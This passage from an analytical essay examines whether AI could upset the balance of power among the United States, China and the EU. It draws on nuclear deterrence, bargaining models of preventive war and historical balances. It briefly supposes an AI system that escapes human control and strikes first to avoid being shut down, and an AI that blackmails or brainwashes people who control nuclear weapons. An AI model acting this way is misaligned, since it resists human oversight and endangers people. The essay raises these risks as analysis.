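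Missile defence has a similar problem, because an opponent can add decoys, fire more missiles or use hypersonic ones, which can change course unpredictably. It could also avoid missiles altogether, and Russia's worries about American defences contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. In an extreme case, a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory and leave them there. Fearon notes that traffickers smuggle in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

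He accepts that AI could still change the outcome of smaller conflicts. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he claims that no lead in AI would let one country safely invade another that had a secure nuclear force.

### Replies to Fearon

One reply is that even a mistaken fear of losing a deterrent may be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who wrote other chapters in the same collection as Fearon, also emphasise what leaders believe. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that two frightened governments in a crisis could each decide to strike first. He also expects countries to build more weapons and take costly or dangerous measures to restore their deterrents. These are reasons to think AI could cause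 a nuclear war, but they don't show that it would let one country win.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that anyone can judge what superintelligence could do, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, no defence will ever look adequate and there is little left to discuss. He prefers to look for limits on what an AI could do. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI could not predict the choice without information about the toss. But Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he thinks nuclear security might then be one of the smaller problems.

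Speed is a more practical difficulty for his argument. A country needs years to build submarines, but a takeoff could last only months. The attacker would face delays too, because it couldn't manufacture the new sensors, interceptors and missiles it needs as fast as AI could design them. Some countermeasures are also quick, such as sending more submarines to sea, dispersing launchers or disconnecting a network. In a fast takeoff, the most serious danger would probably be cyberattacks, which need little new hardware. In a slow takeoff, each side would have time to respond to the other, so the deterrents would be more likely to survive.

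The United States and China each have several kinds of nuclear forces, whereas France, the EU's only nuclear power, depends mainly on four submarines, with at least one at sea at all times. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore threaten France's deterrent sooner than theirs. Even a secure deterrent protects a country much better against conquest than against decline. France could hardly threaten nuclear war over European companies losing their customers to American or Chinese AI, so the EU could keep all its territory and still lose its standing as a power comparable to the United States and China.

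## When does a balance among three powers hold, in theory?

A secure nuclear force may protect a country from conquest, but a government that expects to fall behind could still be tempted to attack while it is strong. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers make the safest balance. Later theorists studied how quickly power shifts, which is a more useful question for AI.

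### Two powers or several?

Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued that conflict declines as the number of poles grows. They called a system stable if no state comes to dominate it, most of its members survive and no large war breaks out, so their definition covers both balance and peace. Two states form one pair, three form three and five form ten, so each state has more possible partners as the number of states grows. According to Haas (1970), they expected this to produce crosscutting alliances, in which states that oppose each other on one issue work together on another.

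Deutsch and Singer also thought that governments have limited attention. A government with one rival can watch it constantly, while a government with four equal rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention, so any one quarrel is less likely to escalate. But they thought a multipolar balance would still destroy itself eventually, though more slowly than a rigid contest between two blocs.

Kenneth Waltz thought a system with two powers was the safest, because each knows which rival to watch and can respond to a threat by building up its own strength, without relying on allies who might desert it. With several powers, a government has to guess who would fight on which side, and may leave a growing threat to somebody else. Haas notes that Waltz pointed to the relative peace after the Second World War as evidence. That is only one period, and nuclear weapons could also explain the peace.

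AI strengthens Waltz's point about miscalculation, because each government has to estimate every other government's AI. That requires two estimates between two governments but six among three, and each of the three must also guess what the other two would do together.

### Why three is a special case

Randall Schweller argued in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) that three major powers behave differently from four or five. If the three are roughly equal, any two can combine to overpower the third, and there is no fourth power to help it. Each therefore has reason to fear that the other two will ally against it, and to ally with one of them first.

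The same arithmetic can also protect the weakest power. Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. If the first two divided the third equally, they would have 52.5 and 47.5, and the second would face a stronger neighbour with no ally left. The second would do better to keep the third independent. A war between the two strongest would also help the third if it stayed out. If the war halved their strengths to 20 and 17.5, the third would be the strongest, at 25.

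Whether any two of the United States, China and the EU could outweigh the third depends on the resource:

| Resource | United States | China | EU or Europe | Could any two outweigh the third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 26% | About 17% | About 17% | Yes |
| Share of AI compute | 72% | About 10% | About 5% | No, the US has more than the others combined |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 4,400 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 2,700 TWh | No, China has more than the others combined |

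Schweller's condition holds for economic output but not for compute. If power in the transition came mainly from compute, China and Europe together could not balance the United States.

The EU is also weaker than the other two in AI and defence, and most of its members are American allies. The United States and the EU together have about 43% of world output to China's 17%. If the EU stayed neutral, the United States would have 26% to China's 17%, and if the EU joined China, those two would have 34% to America's 26%. An election or a trade dispute could change Europe's alignment within months, which would shift the balance much faster than economic growth could.

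China therefore has reason to offer European governments good terms, even if it could never win them as allies. The United States has reason to keep them as allies, but can take them for granted if they have no alternative. The two superpowers could also agree on rules for AI and present those rules to Europe as settled. As long as the EU depends on the United States for its security, the system works mostly like a contest between two powers. It would become a three-way balance only if the EU could side with either power without risking its security.

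### Does equality keep the peace?

In *World Politics* (1958), the starting point of power-transition theory, A. F. K. Organski thought peace was most secure when one satisfied power was far ahead, because weaker states couldn't hope to defeat it. He rejected the assumption, usual in balance-of-power theories, that equal rivals deter each other. He saw a danger of war when a large country industrialised and approached the leader in strength while still unhappy with the rules the leader had made, and he expected the challenger to start it.

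Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gives more attention to the leading state's decline. The cost of the leader's bases, alliances and armed forces tends to rise faster than its income, while its technology spreads to other states. The leader can cut its commitments, find more resources, or fight the challenger before the challenger becomes stronger. Gilpin argues that a great war decides which state will make the rules next.

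On this theory, a large American lead in AI would make war less likely, and the risk would grow as China caught up. Those who want three equal powers would be aiming at the most dangerous arrangement. But Organski was thinking of changes that took decades. During a rapid takeoff, one country could draw level and fall behind again within a few years, and the two governments might not know which was ahead.

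A rising state can usually do better by waiting, because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the standard bargaining models predict that rising states won't go to war, although Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. They add that these models leave out how the international economy affects a country's growth. A rising country has less reason to wait if a stronger one can stop it from growing. American controls on chip sales might put China in that position, but so far they have only slowed its AI industry.

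### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to divide whatever they are disputing in a way that both prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each government has private information about its own strength and an incentive to mislead the other. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has any secrets.

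A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its greater strength later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer such a guarantee to a war, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore attack now if it expects a bad enough peace later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

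Suppose the two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for good. The declining state would win with probability q this year and q′ in any later year. It values next year's benefits at δ times this year's, and war would leave it worse off by d every year from then on.

If it attacks now, it can expect q − d a year, which is worth (q − d)/(1 − δ) in total. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, 1. From next year the rising state has no reason to leave it more than it could get by fighting then, which is q′ − d a year. The declining state therefore does better by attacking if:

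(q − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(q′ − d)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives:

q − δq′ > (1 − δ)(1 + d)

This is Fearon's condition, written in terms of the declining state's chance of winning. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.105 and peace is just possible. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.20, the left-hand side is 0.42 and the declining state attacks.

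| Chance of winning, this year and later | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, then 0.55 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.60, then 0.50 | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| 0.60, then 0.20 | 5.00 | 1.90 |

A permanent 60–40 split would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising one. If they fought and each lost 1 to the war, they would get only 5 and 3. The rising state would gladly promise that split today, but next year, when it was stronger, it would have reason to demand more.

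Speed matters because the rising state can offer only limited compensation in any one year. If the same fall, from 0.60 to 0.20, took eight years at five points a year, the condition for war would never hold, because each year's prize would be enough to make waiting worthwhile for the declining state.

The economic projections in the last section give a rough idea of which shifts would be too fast for compensation to work. If a country's chance of winning a war equaled its share of world output, a leader growing at 20% a year while others grew at 3% would gain three or four percentage points a year, which is slow enough. A leader that doubled its economy every year would gain about 15 points in the first year, which is far too fast. The chance of winning doesn't follow output this closely, but the comparison shows why economic growth has seldom shifted power too quickly. Monteiro and Debs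 describe economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause war as exceedingly rare, though a rapid takeoff could make them less rare.

### How robust is the condition?

A fall of six points in a year seems a very small reason for war. It is enough in Fearon's model partly because the rising state sets the terms, so it keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers. With the same starting chances and δ, and a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 17 points. The size of the dangerous shift therefore depends heavily on which state has more bargaining power, but a fall of 40 points leads to war in both models.

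Powell also shows that several causes of war share one mechanism. Fighting becomes likely when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides save by keeping the peace. One such cause is the uneven growth that Organski described, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also link to this mechanism. Another is an advantage from striking first, because a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. In Powell's model, if war destroys a tenth of the prize and both sides are patient, no peace is safe once striking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. AI that could disable a rival's networks without warning might create such an advantage. Fearon, however, thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, since states often live for years with weapons that favour the attacker.

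The cost of war matters much more once it is large. A cost of d = 0.1 totals one year's prize. If d is 0.5 or more, a state with a 60% chance of winning gains nothing by attacking, however far it expects its power to fall, because war would be worth no more than the one year's prize its rival can offer now. A nuclear war between the United States and China would cost far more than almost any prize. On this theory, open war between them is unlikely unless leaders expect to lose everything or think they can keep the fighting limited.

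### Would anyone fight a preventive war over AGI?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence. It concludes that they create a significant risk of war before one state achieves superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is the more serious. The logic fits this case unusually well because a lead in superintelligence could be very large and very sudden. It is less clear whether leaders would believe this in time to act, and whether an attack would work.

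Rendall and colleagues doubt both. They say that superintelligence is still theoretical and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over an activity that looks harmless, and for this they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attacks by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.

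The model assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize for good, but an attack might also achieve much less than that. A country whose data centres had been bombed could rebuild them, probably underground, and would now have a stronger reason to race. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object more generally that the theory doesn't explain why a preventive war would ever end short of one side's destruction.

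Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and China claims it. A crisis there could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, then escalate because each side was also thinking about AI.

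Smaller attacks seem more plausible. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller discusses cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, which a government could carry out in secret. The attacker would risk much less than in open war, so a smaller shift in power could make such attacks worthwhile. They would also delay the rival for less time, and a government might mistake an accident in a data centre for an attack.

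### When nobody can measure the balance

Both states have so far been assumed to know their chances of winning, but with AI they probably wouldn't. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems.

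A government often can't correct such a mistake by revealing what it has. Fearon gives the example of Japan in 1904, which knew its army was better than Russia thought but would have lost part of its advantage by explaining how it planned to win. This problem is extreme for cyber weapons. A state could prove it can break into a rival's network by describing the flaw it uses, but the rival would then repair it.

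Rivals may also fear a shift that isn't happening. In the example above, suppose the declining state believes its chance of winning will fall from 0.60 to 0.20 if its rival has a secret AI breakthrough, and will otherwise stay at 0.60. Waiting is worth at most 5.5 without the breakthrough and 1.9 with it, while attacking is worth 5. The state would attack if it thought the probability of a breakthrough was above about 14%, so most of the rivals it attacked could have had no breakthrough.

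Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached a similar conclusion in *Known Unknowns* (2014), using the American invasion of Iraq as their case. They argued that the largest and fastest power shifts usually come from military investments that a government chooses to make, such as a nuclear programme. Rivals can deter such an investment by threatening war if they can see it, but otherwise a state may hope to finish in secret, and its rivals may attack on suspicion. An AGI project is similarly hard to see if most of the work happens inside a few data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

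### Would faster development bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important may be coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's strength and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, the longer the ambiguity lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate. She puts AGI 15 to 30 years away, so this period could be long.

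Kreps also thinks governments could use AGI to simulate a blockade or a set of sanctions and see how a rival would probably react. They would need common rules for testing their systems and reporting the results, but they wouldn't need to share the systems themselves. If both sides made similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She admits that shared simulations could give both sides the same mistaken assumptions, and that an AI's errors could build up over a series of decisions.

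Her argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and the amount of compute in use. But she also describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that competition makes companies and governments cut corners and that the pace of change will make crises more likely. If he is right, a faster race would probably also be more secretive.

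More information wouldn't solve the commitment problem either. In the worked example both governments know everything, and the fall from 0.60 to 0.20 still leads to war. Powell argues that Britain fought Germany in 1939 because it had become more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. Learning that a rival was a year from superintelligence could likewise start a war that uncertainty would have delayed. Kreps's case is strongest where the shift that governments fear isn't real, since openness could then show them that it isn't. Openness would be useful however fast the shift, though a slower one would give governments more time to act on what they learned.

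### Assumptions that AI could break

The theory treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how war can result when a state is not. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. If it acted as a single decision-maker, it would accept any settlement that gave it at least 63% of the prize, and its opponent would concede up to 73%. But suppose the state is run by a faction that gets 80% of the state's share if it stays in power and 20% if it loses office. Suppose also that victory would raise the faction's chance of staying in power from 50% to 90%. The faction would then prefer peace only if the state got at least 93% of the prize, which is more than the opponent would concede, so no deal is possible.

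AI could make such divisions more important if control of it helped a government stay in power. Kreps notes that private companies lead most advanced development and follow their own timetables, so a product launch could look to a rival government like a deliberate move. The EU is even less of a single decision-maker.

The examples also assume that the prize stays the same size, but AI could make it much larger. In the model, that growth can make attacking more attractive, although many people hope that abundance would leave less to fight over. If the yearly prize became ten times as large from the second year, attacking would be worth 45.5 and waiting at most 41.5, even for the small fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The rising state would have too little today to compensate its rival for a smaller share of a much richer future. This result would reverse if governments cared more about reaching a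 comfortable level of wealth than about their share, as many voters might.

The assumption that countries cannot make binding commitments could fail, since Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might make such commitments possible. If a rising state could build a promise into systems that it could not later change and that its rival could check, the cause of preventive war would disappear, but nobody has shown how to do this.

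The theory also assumes that people decide whether to fight. Rendall and colleagues worry that competition could lead governments to automate more of that decision, including the launch of nuclear weapons, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. They think a weaker state that was losing ground might find such automation attractive. A machine might judge a crisis more calmly than a frightened leader, but it could also miss something obvious to a person, or an enemy could trick it.

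An AI system that escaped human control would be another party to the dispute. It might expect people to shut it down, and people might fear that it would soon be too powerful to stop, so each could have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

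## How long have past balances of power lasted, and why did they end?

Theories of the balance of power draw mostly on modern Europe, where several great powers coexisted for centuries. Balances elsewhere were usually less stable. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of older or non-European state systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, Rome's Mediterranean, early India and China, the Americas, and East Asia before 1900. It reports that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

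They define hegemony as effective control of other states' foreign policy. They treat a system as dominated if one state has political and military control over most of it, even if some neighbours stay independent.

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will resist a would-be hegemon by forming alliances, building up their own strength and copying its methods. Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why this often fails. Each state would rather leave the resistance to others, and the aspiring hegemon can buy some of them off. Governments may also misjudge which rival is the most dangerous, and help it by weakening a different one. Copying a stronger state's institutions often means taking power or money from people at home who can block the change. And if the leading state can tax and recruit in the lands it conquers, each victory makes the next one easier.

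Large powers at the edge of Europe, such as Russia and later the United States, helped preserve the balance there by siding against any state that threatened to dominate the centre. A global balance has no such outsiders, although a country such as India could grow strong enough to play a similar part.

After reviewing four books, the political scientist Daniel Nexon similarly concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the books' combined evidence, though a weaker one might. None of this evidence shows how likely a particular balance is to fail soon, because a system could stay balanced for three centuries before an empire united it. Eight systems are also a small sample, and historians may know more about those that ended in empires, because empires kept records.

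### Three-power systems

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three historical systems with exactly three great powers. Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire shared the eastern Mediterranean for 80 years, from 281 to 202 BC. The three-way balance among China's Three Kingdoms lasted 51 years in the third century AD, and another among three later Chinese states lasted 43 years in the sixth.

In systems with three great powers, wars that drew in most of the powers and could threaten their survival broke out every 19 years on average, compared with every 39 years in systems with more powers and every 35 years in systems with two. This is weak evidence that three is the most dangerous number, because the three-power systems had only nine such wars, all before AD 600, while the other averages draw on modern great powers with very different governments and weapons. The Three Kingdoms also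 fought almost continuously, so their total depends on where one war stops and the next begins. Wars may also last longer when there are more powers, according to initial statistical results for 1816 to 1992 in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*.

The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two and the weakest none. One explanation is that the strongest power worries that attacking one rival will unite both against it, while the weakest doesn't want to face the winner alone. China is second in AI, but I would not infer much about its intentions from this pattern, because none of the ancient powers risked nuclear retaliation.

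When one of the three powers began to collapse, the others rushed to take its land. Egypt's collapse began with a rebellion in 207 BC, and by late 203 Macedon and the Seleucids had secretly agreed to divide its lands. In sixth-century China, the state that started out weakest, later called Northern Zhou, expanded its army from about 50,000 soldiers in the 550s to 170,000 in 575 through reforms and by taking land from the southern state after a civil war there. In 577 it conquered its main rival.

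The EU could face a version of this, although *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* doesn't count it as a pole and names Russia as the third great power instead. If European cooperation broke down, the United States and China would probably compete for Europe's companies, engineers and chip-making machines rather than its territory.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, collected cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases, 12 of which ended in war. It is named after Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear this caused in Sparta.

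Applying the historical record directly would give a 75% chance of war between the United States and China, but with only 16 cases, the margin of error would run from about 50% to 90% even if they were a random sample. The cases also aren't independent, since the Habsburgs appear in three of the first four. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania objects that Allison's definitions are unclear, that he leaves out other causes of war and that his selection of cases is biased. Hanania also reports that Allison acknowledged his work might not withstand statistical scrutiny. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page describes the project as still assembling its measures of national power. Without them, readers can't easily check when one state was close to displacing another.

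Sweden's war with the Habsburgs, which began in 1630, shows how much the classification of cases matters. Allison counts Sweden as the rising power and the Habsburgs as the ruling power. But the Thirty Years' War was already 12 years old when Sweden joined, and it joined partly because the Habsburgs had reached the Baltic with an army and planned to build a fleet there. Habsburg expansion explains Sweden's entry at least as well as Swedish expansion does.

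According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap* page, three of the four peaceful cases come from the twentieth century. Both cases after 1945, the US–Soviet rivalry and Germany's rise within Europe after the Cold War, ended without war. This could be because of nuclear weapons and alliances, or it could be chance.

Past cases give mixed evidence on whether rapid shifts in power lead to war. England increased its fleet from 39 major ships in 1649 to 80 in 1651, and was at war with the Dutch a year later. But Portugal and Spain didn't fight when the balance between them shifted suddenly after Columbus reached the Americas in 1492. Both were short of money and remembered an inconclusive war in the 1470s. The pope, who could excommunicate either monarch, proposed a line dividing the new lands between them. Portugal rejected it, and in 1494 the two countries agreed on a line further west.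 AI might also create new wealth to divide, but nobody has authority over the United States and China comparable to the pope's over Portugal and Spain.

### Five balances

Averages conceal why a balance survived or failed, so it helps to compare a few cases in more detail.

| Balance | Powers | Duration | Speed of the shift | What held it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States | Seven main states | About 250 years, to 221 BC | Over a century, then nine years of conquest | Changing alliances and copied reforms | Qin conquered the rest |
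| Concert of Europe | Five | 39 years of peace among them, 1815–1854 | Slow at first | Consultation, exhaustion and fear of revolution | Crimean War |
| Britain and Germany | Two of six great powers | 43 years, 1871–1914 | Decades in industry, a few years in armaments | Alliances and British sea power | First World War |
| Naval treaties | Three main navies, five signatories | 14 years, 1922–1936 | Slow under the limits | Agreed ratios for ships that rivals could count | Japan withdrew |
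| Cold War | Two | 42 years with nuclear weapons on both sides, 1949–1991 | Four years to match the atomic bomb | Ability to retaliate | Soviet collapse |

#### China's Warring States

From about 356 BC, Shang Yang, a minister of the state of Qin, registered households for taxes and military service, promoted soldiers for success in battle, and put districts under officials whom the ruler could dismiss. Other states tried similar reforms, some earlier than Qin, but nobles who stood to lose from them often resisted.

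The other states could have combined against Qin, but in 284 BC several of them joined it in crushing Qi, a powerful eastern state that alarmed them more at the time. Qi never recovered enough to lead resistance to Qin. In 260 BC Qin destroyed the main army of Zhao, its strongest remaining rival. By 231 BC the other six large states had survived for two centuries, but that was poor evidence that they were safe, and Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

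#### Europe from 1815 to 1914

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to consult one another about threats to peace, and they admitted France in 1818. They weren't equal, since Britain dominated the seas and Russia had the largest army. But all were tired of war, most of their rulers feared revolution, and they broadly agreed that no state should change Europe's borders alone. They could often settle a dispute at a conference, as they did over Belgian independence in the 1830s.

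The revolutions of 1848 helped bring to power leaders who cared less about these rules. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854, and Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. These wars ended the peace, but the balance lasted because all five powers survived, with Prussia now at the head of a united Germany.

On standard estimates, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from about 9% in 1880 to 15% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 23% to 14%. Each share changed by less than a third of a percentage point a year on average, which is much too slow to make a preventive war worthwhile in the bargaining models.

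Military changes were faster. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all older ones obsolete and wiped out much of Britain's existing lead. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. But Britain then built more of the new ships than Germany, and from 1912 Germany gave priority to its army again, so the naval race was largely over before the First World War.

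By 1914 some German leaders were more worried about Russia than about Britain, because Russia planned to complete a large expansion of its army around 1917. They thought Germany had a better chance of winning a war before then than after. Historians disagree about how much this belief influenced Germany's decisions in July 1914, but Russia's growing strength fits the theory of preventive war better than Britain's slow decline does. Classifying the case as Britain against Germany may therefore hide the most dangerous shift in power, Russia's rise relative to Germany.

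#### The naval treaties

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began another race to build battleships. In the Washington treaty of 1922 they agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and to stop most new construction for ten years. Battleships suited an agreement like this because they took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch. During the talks, American codebreakers read Japan's instructions to its delegation, so the United States knew that Japan would accept less than it was demanding.

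Competition moved to other ships. Navies built more cruisers, whose numbers the powers didn't limit until 1930. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which later replaced battleships as the most important warships. Japan, which wanted equality, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw at the end of 1936. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaties had allowed, and American intelligence underestimated its size for years.

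The limits had favoured Japan more than many of its admirals admitted, because without them the United States, with its much larger industry, could build far more ships. In 1940 Congress approved a naval expansion that Japan couldn't match. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from roughly 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Japan attacked in December 1941, partly because of this expected decline and partly because an American oil embargo was exhausting its reserves. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the theory's prediction that a state will fight if it expects a large and rapid decline.

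A similar lesson could apply to AI. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, so a limit that held American and Chinese computing power to a ratio of 5:3 would favour China far more than an open race would, even though it would formally make China the junior power.

#### The Cold War and the unused monopoly

The United States had several reasons not to use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Americans wanted peace, and their armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years. Some officials also thought a preventive war would be wrong.

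The American monopoly on atomic bombs was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946 and a couple of hundred by the end of 1949, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon report, an American military study, estimated that a planned atomic offensive would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was most likely to get its first bomb in 1953, but with help from spies it tested one in August 1949.

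American restraint is only limited evidence about how a government would use a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States probably didn't have one. A government that could disable a rival's weapons without a long war would be more tempted to act. The case is better evidence that a government may miss its chance by misjudging how fast a rival is catching up.

The United States and the Soviet Union later both had enough protected weapons to retaliate after an attack. The United States began submarine patrols with nuclear missiles in 1960, and satellites soon made it easier for each side to count the other's launchers. The balance ended in 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved after years of economic failure and political upheaval, although it still had thousands of usable warheads.

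### Russell's forecast and nuclear luck

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would be extinct, the survivors of a catastrophic fall in population would have returned to barbarism, or a single government would have a monopoly on all major weapons. None of these happened. In 2000 the United States was far stronger than any other country, but Russia and China still had nuclear weapons.

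Russell expected the quarrel between the Soviet Union and the West to continue until both sides had many atomic bombs, and then to become a nuclear war. In the late 1940s he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He had reason to worry, since politicians still talked about winning a nuclear war.

Russell didn't foresee that the balance would become easier to maintain. Once both sides could retaliate after any attack, neither had to strike first to save its weapons, and leaders gradually accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. Weapons kept advancing, and hydrogen bombs were up to a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, but this made retaliation more terrible without making it less likely. No country built a reliable defence against a large missile attack, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union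 agreed to limit their attempts to build one. Russell's reasoning might have worked better if either side had kept finding new ways to disarm the other, and many people expect AI to provide such ways.

Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships before Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped to dissuade him. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Neither case proves that one person prevented a disaster, because others might have stopped it if these two had chosen differently.

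The absence of a nuclear war from 1949 to 1991 is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If the risk averaged 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for those 42 years was about 66%. At 2% a year it was 43%, and at 5% it was 12%. By the usual statistical standard, the absence of war rules out only average risks above about 7% a year.

A common argument about AI may repeat Russell's mistake by concluding that because rivalry between great powers can't last forever, it must soon give way to one dominant power. Such rivalry may have to end eventually, but that doesn't mean it will end soon.

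### Which comparisons fit AI?

The first test is whether rivals can see what is changing. Rivals could count battleships, and American aircraft detected radioactive dust within days of the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show how capable the models inside are. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which needs observable facilities and has a narrow range of uses. Military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way, so checking either could require access to both military and commercial secrets. The naval treaties are therefore a reasonable model for counting chips but a poor one for limiting what AI can do. The treaties also suggest that developers would shift their efforts to whatever an agreement left out, such as better software.

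AI models seem to spread faster than past weapons. Germany needed about three years to match the *Dreadnought* and the Soviet Union four to match the atomic bomb, while the best Chinese models trail American ones by five to eight months. The shorter lag is reassuring only if AI improves slowly, because even a few months would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. Having the technology also doesn't ensure that a country uses it well. Qin's neighbours could observe its reforms for more than a century, but few of them reformed as thoroughly. A country with excellent AI models could likewise fall behind if it can't change its ministries, armed forces or firms.

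The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker because private companies develop AI. The American government ran its atomic bomb project and controlled the result. Private companies built warships before 1914, but mostly to government orders. AI companies earn much of their money from civilian customers and decide when to release new models, so a promise from the American or Chinese government means little unless that government can enforce it on its own companies.

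The Dutch East India Company may be a better parallel for AI companies. The Dutch government gave it the right to build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties in Asia, where its competition with an English company added to the rivalry between England and the Dutch Republic. AI companies have no such powers, and governments could regulate them much more easily than a seventeenth-century state could supervise a company months away by sea. But the example suggests that commercial competition can worsen relations between states even if neither government intends it to.

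Nuclear retaliation is the part of the Cold War that carries over most directly, because the weapons still exist and should still deter an invasion. But they didn't prevent the Soviet Union's economic failure. AI also has no equivalent of a missile submarine, which can survive a first strike and retaliate, because a country that lost its data centres couldn't use them to strike back.

No past weapon could pursue aims of its own, so these cases can't show what would happen if AI could. A shared fear of losing control of AI might encourage cooperation, as fear of revolution did after 1815. But it might not if each government thought only its rivals' AI was dangerous.

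*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes how the eastern Mediterranean balance ended after Egypt and several Greek cities asked Rome for help against Macedon and the Seleucids. Rome defeated both, but it was too strong for its allies to control, and within two centuries it ruled the whole region, including Egypt. In a loose parallel, a government losing to a rival might give an AI system more control over the country's defence than it would accept in peacetime. The Greeks knew that Rome had its own interests, whereas a government might not discover an AI system's aims until it already depended on the system.

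## Could deterrence or agreement keep the balance while AI advances?

A government that fears a sudden shift in power can try to prevent it without going to war. It can threaten to wreck a rival's AI project, or it can agree with the rival that both will hold back. By late 2026 the United States and China had formally adopted neither policy, though they had begun to talk.

### Deterrence by sabotage

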